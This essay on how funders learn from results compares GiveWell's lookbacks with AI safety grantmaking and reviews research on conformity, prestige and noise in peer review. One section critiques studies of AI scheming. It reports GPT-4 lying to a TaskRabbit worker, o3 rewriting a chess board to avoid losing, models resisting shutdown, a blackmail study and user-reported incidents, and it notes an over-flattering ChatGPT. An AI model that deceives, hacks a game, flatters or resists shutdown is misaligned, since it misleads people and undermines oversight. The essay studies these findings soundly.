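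This kind of correction is also rare. GiveWell had dealt with hundreds of organisations by 2018, and very few had tested their programmes so rigorously. The only other top charity it had removed since 2011 was the Against Malaria Foundation, which it dropped in 2013 over doubts that the charity could use more money soon, and reinstated in 2014. Charities also have a reason to avoid such trials, since a poor result can lose them a recommendation they might have kept without running the trial.

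### Predictions that nobody checked

VillageReach, which worked on immunisation logistics in Mozambique, is a messier example. GiveWell once estimated that VillageReach could save a life for $1,000, and ranked it first in 2009, 2010 and much of 2011. VillageReach received over $2 million because of the recommendation. At the estimated price, that money would have saved about 2,000 lives.

GiveWell later reanalysed the data behind the recommendation. When Hoffman asked why it hadn't published a review of the long-run results, GiveWell replied that this wasn't a priority, because it had found problems with VillageReach's expansion and reasons to doubt its own original conclusion about the pilot. But on its public page, GiveWell attributed the removal to the charity's limited room for more funding. Hoffman thought few readers of that page would realise that GiveWell now considered the original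 recommendation a probable mistake. GiveWell still included the $2 million in the total it used to measure its own impact.

So GiveWell did change its mind, but by looking again at old evidence. Nobody found out how many lives the $2 million had saved.

Hoffman thought this was true of GiveWell's work in general. It checked that charities had delivered what they promised, but not how deaths or disease changed where its money went. GiveWell had evidence that people received and used the Against Malaria Foundation's nets. The charity had also expected to collect malaria case rates from the areas it served, and in 2016 it shared some. GiveWell didn't analyse the data closely, because the charity itself thought they were too poor to show real trends, and GiveWell planned to stop following the charity's efforts to collect them.

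Ignoring bad data is reasonable, since recorded cases can rise just because more people visit clinics. But doing so left the question unanswered, and GiveWell could have paid for better data, as it now does in Ondo. Hoffman still thought GiveWell was unusually good for a major funder. He contrasted it with the Gates Foundation, which had responded to a question about its impact by describing how much the developing world had improved overall.

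### What GiveWell found when it looked back

GiveWell now publishes "lookbacks", which compare what it expected from a grant with what it believes happened, usually two or three years later. In July 2025, someone replying to a reader on GiveWell's behalf said that it had previously reviewed the performance of charities but had "never conducted a formal evaluation of our past grants until now". The reply came eight years after Hoffman's essay and largely confirms his complaint.

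GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025) covers a grant to New Incentives, which pays carers in northern Nigeria small sums to have children vaccinated, and one to Helen Keller Intl, which supports vitamin A supplements for young children. The third row in the table comes from GiveWell's *Lookback* on chlorine dispensers in Kenya, Uganda and Malawi, published in September 2025.

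| Grant | Deaths averted, original estimate | Deaths averted, revised estimate | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Incentives, $17 million | 4,300 | 7,900 | Each child cost about $20 to enrol, not $40 |
| Helen Keller Intl, first $5.5 million | 2,200 | 450 | Less vitamin A deficiency than expected, and more children who would have had supplements anyway |
| Chlorine dispensers, 2022 and 2023 | 2,300 | 1,900 | Fewer people using the dispensers |

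The first two revisions reverse the ranking of the grants. In dollars per death averted, the original and revised figures are

New Incentives: $17 million ÷ 4,300 ≈ $4,000, then $17 million ÷ 7,900 ≈ $2,200

Helen Keller: $5.5 million ÷ 2,200 = $2,500, then $5.5 million ÷ 450 ≈ $12,200

A donor choosing between Helen Keller and New Incentives at the start would have picked Helen Keller, which now looks more than five times worse. This was partly luck, since the fall of the Nigerian currency probably helped make New Incentives cheaper.

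Nobody counted these deaths, before or after. GiveWell reran its model with newer information about costs, coverage and disease, and it is still very unsure how common vitamin A deficiency is in Nigeria. The checks can also be wrong. Twelve days after publishing the first lookbacks, GiveWell found that it had underestimated the effect of all its funding for New Incentives, and it raised its estimate from about 27,000 deaths averted to about 45,000.

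#### The dispensers

The dispenser grant, of about $65 million, shows how a proxy can mislead even careful people. GiveWell projected that 55% of the people served would chlorinate their water. Evidence Action's own monitoring in 2023 put the figure at 56%, so the forecast looked accurate.

Then a separate study in Kenya that covered some of the same area found much lower chlorine use. Evidence Action ran a follow-up survey there, which suggested that about 40% fewer people were using the dispensers than it had believed. GiveWell had no direct evidence for Uganda and Malawi, so in the September lookback it roughly guessed that there were 25% fewer users there than previously estimated. It also paid for independent surveys in both countries. According to GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 25*, these found roughly 2 million users instead of 5 million. Evidence Action's *Following the evidence, even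 when it's hard* puts the shortfall in people with detectable chlorine in their water at about 70%.

Evidence Action checked its data by, for example, phoning some households again and looking for odd patterns. These checks showed whether staff had followed the procedure, but the procedure itself was biased. Evidence Action found households through the volunteers who promoted the dispensers, and the volunteers' lists tended to leave out people who didn't use the dispensers. The people collecting the data worked alongside the people running the programme, and everyone wanted it to succeed. They measured chlorine by matching a water sample to a colour wheel by eye, so their hopes could influence the readings.

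GiveWell decided not to renew its funding in Uganda and Malawi, and Evidence Action is closing the dispenser programme in Malawi and cutting it back in Uganda. The correction came about four years after the grant and might have taken longer without the overlapping study in Kenya. It was far larger than the 25% that GiveWell had guessed. AI risk funders usually have to rely on such guesses because they get no results to correct them.

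#### Deaths after net campaigns

GiveWell has also begun to answer Hoffman's main complaint directly. The Democratic Republic of the Congo hands out nets one province at a time, so children born at the same time can have very different protection depending on where they live. GiveWell's researchers treated this as a natural experiment and used a large household survey to compare the survival of children born before and after campaigns.

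GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 29*, recorded in April 2026, reports that the campaigns cut the risk of death by around a quarter. GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”* gives a more cautious figure of 16% lower mortality among children born in the year after a campaign, a fall of 1.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.8 points to a rise of 0.3, so the result for that year alone is compatible with no effect. The pooled result for all children born after campaigns was statistically significant. The analysis covers rural areas with a lot of malaria, where GiveWell's model implies that mortality would fall by at most about 14%.

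The analysis is encouraging but not conclusive, and GiveWell had a stake in the result. *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* says the analysis contributed to GiveWell's largest grant ever, which GiveWell expects to avert about 67,000 deaths. GiveWell has paid an independent researcher to repeat the analysis and is reviewing the results.

The survey method and the differences in timing had been available for years, and GiveWell has funded the Against Malaria Foundation's nets since 2012. In GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), Alex Cohen, who leads the team behind the lookbacks, says that GiveWell had lacked staff time and that AI tools helped with the analysis. GiveWell's chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, believes that systematic reviews like these are extremely rare among funders. Much of global health therefore probably gets less correction than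 GiveWell does.

### How much still depends on judgement

Deworming shows that a programme backed by trials can still depend heavily on judgement. Charities give schoolchildren cheap pills that kill parasitic worms. Hoffman, in *Effective Altruism is not a no-brainer*, describes the evidence as a pyramid. The base is strong evidence that the pills kill worms. The middle is two controlled trials, only one of them properly randomised, which found better school attendance and test scores. The trials took place in neighbouring areas at about the same time, when infection rates were probably unusually high because of El Niño. The top is a single study that found higher incomes years later, and most of deworming's estimated value depends on it.

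Hoffman read GiveWell's spreadsheet as implying a 70% chance that this study was wrong, and a 70% chance that the effect, if real, wouldn't carry over to other times and places. The chance that the effect is both real and general is then

0.3 × 0.3 = 9%

Someone who put both doubts at 50% would get 25%, and would value deworming almost three times as highly after reading the same study. GiveWell's staff were more sceptical and thought it appropriate to count only 1–2% of the effect in the original trials, partly because worm infections are much less common where the charities now work. The 13% that GiveWell used in 2023 accounted for fewer factors, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show that GiveWell became more confident.

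Hoffman considered the programme worth funding, but wouldn't have been very surprised if routine deworming did more harm than good in ordinary conditions. Other outsiders, McGuire, Plant and Dupret (2022), raised twelve objections in *A dozen doubts about GiveWell's numbers*, ten of them about specific inputs for malaria prevention, cash transfers and deworming. A new trial could settle the question about income, but only after the children in it had grown up.

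GiveWell also makes grants that resemble AI policy work. One paid the nonprofit Results for Development to help Tanzania's government keep clinics stocked with amoxicillin, an antibiotic for pneumonia. The share of clinics with the drug rose from about 50% in 2017 to about 90% in 2022, but the government had wanted to increase supplies anyway. GiveWell's Adam Salisbury compared amoxicillin with medicines the grant hadn't covered and found that their supply had also risen, though more slowly. He then went to Tanzania and asked officials what the nonprofit had done for them, and they described a better method of forecasting demand.

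Salisbury thinks the grant probably helped, and would support one like it again. For future grants of this kind, he wants to give more weight to how good the nonprofit's relationship with the government is and whether officials recommend it. So people who are used to trial evidence also rely more on reputation when they can't get much of it. The simple model of a rational donor predicts this, and it makes the same behaviour in AI risk funders look less suspicious.

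### A difference of degree, until the last step

Trials usually validate a type of programme, such as handing out bed nets, and funders then rely on the result in other places. Relying on an earlier trial is weaker than measuring what each grant achieved, because the effect may not carry over. No Lean Season's effect had nearly vanished by 2017, even though the programme was in the same region and had the same local partner. Mitchell and colleagues cite similar disappointments in education, public health and small loans, and a broader finding that larger programmes tend to have smaller effects.

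But once a type of programme has been validated, a funder can use that evidence to interpret its other measurements. When GiveWell learned that far fewer people were using the dispensers, it could work out roughly how much less good they were doing, because trials had estimated how much chlorinated water reduces child deaths. That estimate is uncertain too. GiveWell's best guess is that the programme cut deaths among young children by 6%, with the middle half of the plausible range at 3% to 10%. If an AI safety funder learned that a tool had a third as many users as it had thought, it could conclude only that the tool had a third of an unknown and possibly harmful effect.

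The net analysis shows how large this gap is. Suppose an observer wants to compare two hypotheses: that net campaigns cut mortality by about 1.1 percentage points, as GiveWell's model implies at most, or that they do nothing. The estimate was 1.3 points, and its confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.8. If errors are normally distributed, the likelihood ratio in favour of the nets is

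exp{[1.3² − (1.3 − 1.1)²] ÷ (2 × 0.8²)} ≈ 3.6

An observer who started at 50% should move to about 78%. This is one inconclusive study, and GiveWell can add it to earlier trials. By contrast, if an AI risk programme eliminated a 10% risk of catastrophe, the same observer should move only to 53% after seeing the world survive.

At most steps between funding and results, the two fields differ in degree. Both have to guess what would have happened without a grant, and both can fool themselves about adoption. At the final step, the difference is closer to one of kind. Researchers have measured whether nets prevent deaths and could do so again with funding, but nobody has measured whether any type of AI safety programme prevents catastrophes, and more money wouldn't make that possible.

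The critique therefore holds only as a claim about how long mistakes can last. Global health donors do not know what each of their grants achieved, and their mistakes do not come to light automatically. But it took about a year to drop No Lean Season and about four to find out about the dispensers, and a mistaken belief about which research makes AI safer could easily last longer than either mistake did.

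Most of GiveWell's corrections came from costs, coverage and the number of users, which can also be checked in parts of AI risk work. AI risk funders therefore can't blame a lack of correction entirely on the missing final outcome. For example, a funder could pay someone with no ties to a grantee to find out whether AI companies use the grantee's safety tool, and whether they would have built something similar without it.

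## Evidence on whether status decides when quality is hard to see

Critics of AI risk work say that people fall back on status when they can't see results. Researchers have tested versions of this idea on students, music listeners and peer reviewers, and it holds up fairly well. Hardly anyone has tested it in AI safety, where most of the evidence is testimony and case histories.

### Following other people on hard questions

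In *A Theory of Social Comparison Processes* (1954), the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people want to evaluate their opinions, and that they compare them with other people's when they have no objective test. He also thought that people prefer to compare themselves with others who are fairly similar. If so, AI safety researchers who wonder whether a plan makes sense will mostly ask other AI safety researchers. But this was a hypothesis, and it gives no estimate of how often people change their opinions after comparing them.

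Baron, Vandello and Brunsman (1996) measured conformity in *The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research*. Students looked at a picture of a culprit and then tried to pick the same person out of a line-up. On some trials, two actors posing as students first gave the same wrong answer. In the hard version, the pictures appeared too briefly for students to be sure. To vary the stakes, the researchers told some students they were only trying out the test, and others that the police would use it and that the most accurate students would win $20.

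| How often students repeated the wrong answer | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Easy version | 33% | 16% |
| Hard version | 35% | 51% |

Higher stakes made students more independent when they could see the answer for themselves, and less independent when they couldn't. AI risk work has very high stakes and very hard questions, so caring about the right answer may not protect people from conformity. The comparison is limited because the students had seconds to decide and couldn't ask the actors for reasons, while AI researchers can argue for years. Following others is also often sensible when the evidence is poor, and it failed in this experiment because the researchers had the actors give wrong answers.

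Opinions can also build on one another without anyone pressuring anyone else. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) let 14,341 people listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some listeners chose independently. The rest were split among eight separate "worlds" and could see how often others in their world had downloaded each song.

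The download counts made the most popular songs even more popular, but different songs ranked first in different worlds. The song ranked 26th among the independent listeners came first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere in the rankings.

In a later experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts reversed the counts so that the least popular songs appeared most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real. The very best songs eventually recovered, presumably because listeners could hear how good they were.

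A research programme's early funding and citations could attract more of both in the same way, even if everyone involved is honest and nobody is especially deferential. Researchers can read a paper much as listeners can hear a song, which should help them reject very poor work. But if they can't tell whether a programme reduces risk, a mediocre one that got early support could stay popular for a long time.

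### Bias and noise in peer review

The actors in the line-up study posed as ordinary students, and the download counts came from strangers, so neither experiment tested prestige. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested it by asking reviewers to judge an economics paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, a former student of Smith's with 42.

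The researchers invited about 3,300 people to review the paper, according to a summary in *Pandora's Box*. Of those who saw only Smith's name on the invitation, 38.5% agreed to review it, compared with 28.5% of those who saw only Inoua's. People who agree because they admire Smith might also judge the paper more favorably. To avoid this, the researchers took reviewers who had accepted an invitation with no name on it and randomly gave them one of three versions of the paper. The share who recommended rejection was 23% when only Smith was named, 48% when no author was named, and 65% when only Inoua was named.

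The text was the same each time, so the names must have made the difference. This was one paper in one field, and the two names may have suggested differences in age or nationality as well as fame. Even so, a gap of 42 percentage points is very large.

More reviewers wouldn't have fixed it. Suppose an editor asks nine reviewers and follows the majority. If each reviewer recommends rejection at the rates above, the chance that a majority does so is

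Smith's name: about 3.5%

Inoua's name: about 83%

The gap has grown from 42 points to 79. A famous name biases reviewers in the same direction, so averaging their opinions doesn't remove the bias. Averaging does reduce noise, the scatter that remains in their opinions when they all have the same information.

Two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, measured noise in peer review. In 2014 the programme chairs sent about 170 of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees, as Cortes and Lawrence (2021) describe in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger version run in 2021.

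| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the analysis | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed about acceptance | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random choices | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Papers accepted by one committee that the other rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

The committees did better than chance, but about half the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had run its review again. In 2021, the two committees reached opposite decisions on 24 papers even though each committee was unanimous. Reviewers couldn't see the authors' names, so these results don't show favouritism towards famous researchers.

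The committees agreed even less on which papers were the very best. In 2021 one committee picked 29 of the duplicated papers for special presentations and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. A funder that backs a handful of outstanding proposals may be choosing more arbitrarily than one that funds most of the decent ones. Cortes and Lawrence also followed the 2014 papers for seven years and found that reviewers' scores predicted citations among rejected papers but not among accepted ones. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting good ones.

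Adding reviewers would help with this kind of error. The average final scores from the two 2021 committees had a correlation of 0.586. If reviewers' errors are unrelated, doubling the size of both committees would raise it to

(2 × 0.586) ÷ (1 + 0.586) ≈ 0.74

A high correlation wouldn't prove that the scores were right, because reviewers who all favour famous authors will also agree with one another.

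Prestige can influence reviews when quality is hard to judge, because a reviewer who can't decide about a paper has more reason to consider the author's name. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compared 71 computer science conferences and found that newcomers to a conference had a smaller share of its papers when reviewers could see authors' names. The gap was clearest for newcomers who had already published at other conferences, which suggests that reviewers preferred insiders rather than just screening out beginners. But the researchers didn't assign the review methods at random, so the conferences may have differed in other ways.

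### When expert intuition deserves trust

Experienced grantmakers may feel that they can recognise good work without needing a name. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) examines when people should trust such feelings. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose quick judgements were often excellent. They agreed that the situation has to contain reliable clues about what will happen, and that the expert needs enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. An expert's confidence is a poor guide, because people can feel just as sure when these conditions are not met.

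Grantmakers can partly meet these conditions when they judge whether an applicant will finish a project. Sempere found that an applicant's past work is a useful clue, and the result is usually visible within a few years. But the feedback is slow, and funders don't always look for it, which may be why Open Philanthropy's staff did only slightly better on such predictions than someone who always answered 50%. Grantmakers get no clear feedback on whether a project will reduce the chance of a catastrophe, and nobody knows whether reliable clues exist.

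Feedback on research taste is similarly mixed. Researchers who choose experiments on current AI models can learn within hours or days whether they chose well, but those who choose which problem to study may never find out. Kahneman and Klein warned that professionals often have real skill in one part of their job and none in another, without noticing where their skill ends. Their example was auditors who handle accounts well but are much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Likewise, someone who is excellent at designing experiments may be poor at judging which problems matter.

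Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who believed he could tell which patients were about to develop typhoid by feeling their tongues. His predictions came true because he didn't wash his hands between patients and so spread the infection. A grantmaker who predicts that a research area will flourish and then funds work in it may get similar confirmation, since the funding itself can make the area grow.

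### Scheming and the talking apes

The comparison with ape-language research that Ford mentioned comes from *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper by twelve researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They examined how far studies of AI scheming had repeated the mistakes of scientists who believed that apes could learn human language.

Ape language researchers had some wonderful stories, such as that of Washoe, a chimpanzee who learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace was also an enthusiast, and hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for wild apes. But Terrace recorded every session and counted Nim's signs. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was a string of 16 signs begging for an orange. Funders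 withdrew after he published these results.

Summerfield and colleagues found similar weaknesses in research on scheming. They thought researchers relied too much on anecdotes, often had no proper comparison group, lacked a clear theory of what would count as scheming, and described AI models as if they had human intentions. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to get help with a test meant to keep out bots. People who repeat it often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web on the model's behalf.

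Another study reported that AI models hacked a chess program to avoid losing. Summerfield and colleagues accepted this claim for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. But the study also counted some unexpected moves as hacking, though these could have been bad moves. Summerfield and colleagues thought that menacing stories made other results seem more alarming than they were. For example, a model told to recommend one dessert and then informed that another was better might waver between the two. This would frighten nobody, but some experiments in which models resist being shut down have much the same structure.

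This is good evidence of weak methods, but it doesn't show that status caused them. Summerfield and colleagues warned of groupthink in the small community behind most of the papers, but they didn't count the authors or compare the community with other young fields. A worried researcher working alone could overinterpret a chatbot's behaviour just as easily. Several of the ape researchers seem to have fooled themselves through affection and ambition, which required no deference to others.

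One researcher who worked on four of the criticised papers welcomed the critique and agreed that the field needed better controls and more care with anecdotes. The researcher argued that the right method depends on the question, because measuring how often a model misbehaves requires a comparison group, but a single clear example is enough to disprove a claim that it never does. The researcher also defended describing models in terms of beliefs and goals, and said that the blackmail study's artificial set-up had been disclosed from the start. This is a much better response than the one Karnofsky complained of in 2012, when people at the Singularity Institute tended to blame outsiders' reasoning.

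Members of the field have also debunked alarming findings. For example, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained why a model had resisted shutdown. Neel Nanda, who runs the team, told Wiblin that it wants decision-makers to hear when a demonstration isn't really scary, so that they will believe it when one is.

Later evidence suggests that the problem the researchers described was real. Common Dreams reported on a study that collected nearly 700 apparent incidents of scheming between October 2025 and March 2026 from users of the social network X. These are also anecdotes, and reports could become more common just because more people use AI agents. Gray Swan's tests address Summerfield's complaint better because they measure how often different models cheat in the same scenarios.

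### Why interpretability became popular

Dan Hendrycks has made a claim that is more directly about status, that Anthropic's leaders and like-minded grantmakers had too much influence over interpretability. He made it in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an AI Frontiers article written with Laura Hiscott, but most of the article is about the field's record. For example, some methods for highlighting the parts of an image that matter to a model gave similar pictures even after researchers had scrambled parts of the model. In another case, researchers spent months studying how one large model did a single task, and their explanation worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

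Hendrycks and Hiscott make the claim about influence in part of one sentence near the end, where they write that the attention interpretability gets should depend more on results than on the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers close to them. They give no evidence about who persuaded whom. Just before this, they suggest a different cause, that mathematically minded researchers find the subject beautiful. Hendrycks also works on a rival approach that looks for patterns across many neurons, so he had a stake in where attention and money went.

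The encyclopedia article *Mechanistic interpretability* offers some support. It reports that Chris Olah wrote the interpretability part of Open Philanthropy's 2021 request for research proposals. Olah had coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and co-founded Anthropic. The foundation may have chosen him only because he knew the most about the subject, but that would still have given a leading advocate a say in what applicants proposed.

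*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) shows how the label "mechanistic" came to depend on social ties. Researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, had been studying the inner workings of language models for years before newcomers arrived from the AI safety community. People now sometimes call a paper "mechanistic" because of who wrote it rather than how the work was done. Some of these earlier researchers have adopted the label because it attracts students and money.

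Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the older group, and their paper is a history rather than a controlled comparison. Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, before Anthropic existed, to distinguish the approach from image-highlighting methods that many researchers had begun to distrust. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the founders with an approach they consider crucial and new for the study of images, even though language researchers already had something similar.

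Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the work as a challenge to the conventional wisdom, held for decades, that nobody could understand what happens inside these models. That is a fair point about how the work began, but a research programme that starts by challenging accepted opinion can later become the safe choice for someone who wants a grant.

Nanda agrees with Hendrycks that interpretability is probably too popular compared with other safety research, but he explains its popularity differently. He told Wiblin that people love the puzzle of understanding an alien mind, and that newcomers have good tutorials and can start without much computing power. Funders could still have some influence under this explanation, since Nanda mentioned tutorials from the training programme ARENA, which Ford reports is funded by a small circle of donors close to effective altruism.

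*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) shows that academics can value the work for other reasons. Potts, who works at Stanford, thinks interpretability has already improved AI models and will help linguists and cognitive scientists. But he wrote that he had no success story in safety. For example, when a version of ChatGPT became absurdly flattering, people discovered and fixed the problem by studying its behaviour, apparently without help from interpretability. Anthropic's later work on how Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises tests came closer to a success, although it used a very simple technique.

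Hendrycks has a good case that by 2025 interpretability had become more popular than its safety results justified. His explanation for this is plausible but unproven. Google DeepMind scaled back its work on sparse autoencoders in March 2025, a month before Amodei published an essay calling for more interpretability research, so Anthropic's leaders didn't decide what every lab worked on. But Google DeepMind pays its own researchers, so academics and nonprofits that depend on grants would be a better test of how much grantmakers' opinions influence research.

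### What nobody has measured in AI safety

No published study appears to have had reviewers score AI safety grant applications with and without the applicants' names. No one seems to have checked whether citations or forum votes in the field depend on an author's standing when the work is equally good. The closest study is *TASTE*, in which safety researchers often disagreed about which proposals were better. An AI model had written the proposals, so the researchers had no famous applicants to favour. Like the NeurIPS experiments, the study shows that judgments vary between reviewers, but not that prestige affects them.

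The remaining evidence is testimony. *Doing EA Better*, a long post by about ten anonymous members of the effective altruism movement, accuses the movement of mistaking seniority and shared beliefs for expertise. Most of the writers worked on existential risk. They said people who depend on a few closely connected funders are afraid to criticise the movement's basic assumptions. They cited two researchers, Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who said they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors by writing a critical paper. According to the post, several senior figures had tried to stop the paper's publication, largely because they feared it would offend funders.

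The post acknowledges that prominent funders say they welcome criticism. Its writers were self-selected, and outsiders can't check much of what they describe. Still, a shortage of named critics isn't reassuring if people are afraid to speak. The post shows that some insiders believed their funding depended on their opinions, and that belief could discourage them from speaking even if it was mistaken.

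More ordinary habits may also matter. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for his team, told Ford that it's much easier to deal with someone he already knows than to check a stranger. This gives well-connected applicants an advantage even if he doesn't mean to favour them. Authors who want to join the AI Alignment Forum, where researchers post much of the field's work, must earn the trust of existing members, and having a job in the field isn't enough.

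One doctoral student described how an idea can then spread. People read an intuitive blog post and call its claim worth looking into. Others hear this so often that they assume the claim is probably true, and eventually start projects that depend on it. The student pointed out that this could happen whether or not the claim is true. The process closely resembles the effect of download counts in the music experiment, but nobody has traced how often it happens.

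### Signs that status doesn't decide everything

The best single piece of evidence against the critics is that Google DeepMind changed course after disappointing test results. In a talk on the decision, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that particular case studies had influenced him.

But Nanda is one of the best-known people in interpretability, and less prominent critics had raised doubts earlier. The forum post *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* describes a presentation on the subject at which its author struggled when someone asked what the point was. The charge of community bias would be stronger if other researchers changed course because Nanda did, and weaker if they did so because of the test results. Comparing when researchers left and the reasons they gave might help to separate these explanations.

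The field has also become more open. Ford reports that applications to the training programme MATS rose roughly twentyfold in three years, and that AI safety is now a very popular subject in university computer science departments. The newcomers have different training and different friends, so researchers in the field should be less likely to all make the same mistakes. How much this helps depends on who teaches the newcomers, because students who learn from established members what good research looks like may also adopt their assumptions.

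Prestige can also be a useful clue to quality. *Factors affecting time to publication in information science* explains the sociologist Robert Merton's argument that a scientist's standing reflects other people's judgements of the average quality of their past work. The study found that publication times differed between each journal's ten leading authors and everyone else, and that the difference was larger at journals where reviewers could see names. So names seem to matter in themselves, though publication time is a crude measure.

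A simple example shows why even a fair reviewer might use a name. Suppose that 30% of proposals from well-known researchers are good, compared with 10% from unknown ones, and that a reviewer can tell good proposals from bad ones 70% of the time. If the reviewer likes a proposal, the chance that it really is good is

well-known author: (0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 50%

unknown author: (0.1 × 0.7) ÷ (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 21%

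If the reviewer were right 99% of the time, the figures would be 98% and 92%, and the author's name would hardly matter. Even an unprejudiced reviewer would therefore rely more on status when quality is hard to see. The reviewers in Huber's study may have reasoned partly this way.

It is hard to know where the 30% and the 10% come from. If reviewers judged the earlier proposals knowing who had written them, well-known researchers may seem better than they are, and each favourable review will add to their reputation. In AI safety, people can check some of what a reputation rests on, such as whether an experiment replicates or a tool works, but not whether the work made a catastrophe less likely. A researcher's reputation is therefore better evidence that their next paper will be sound than that it will reduce the risk.
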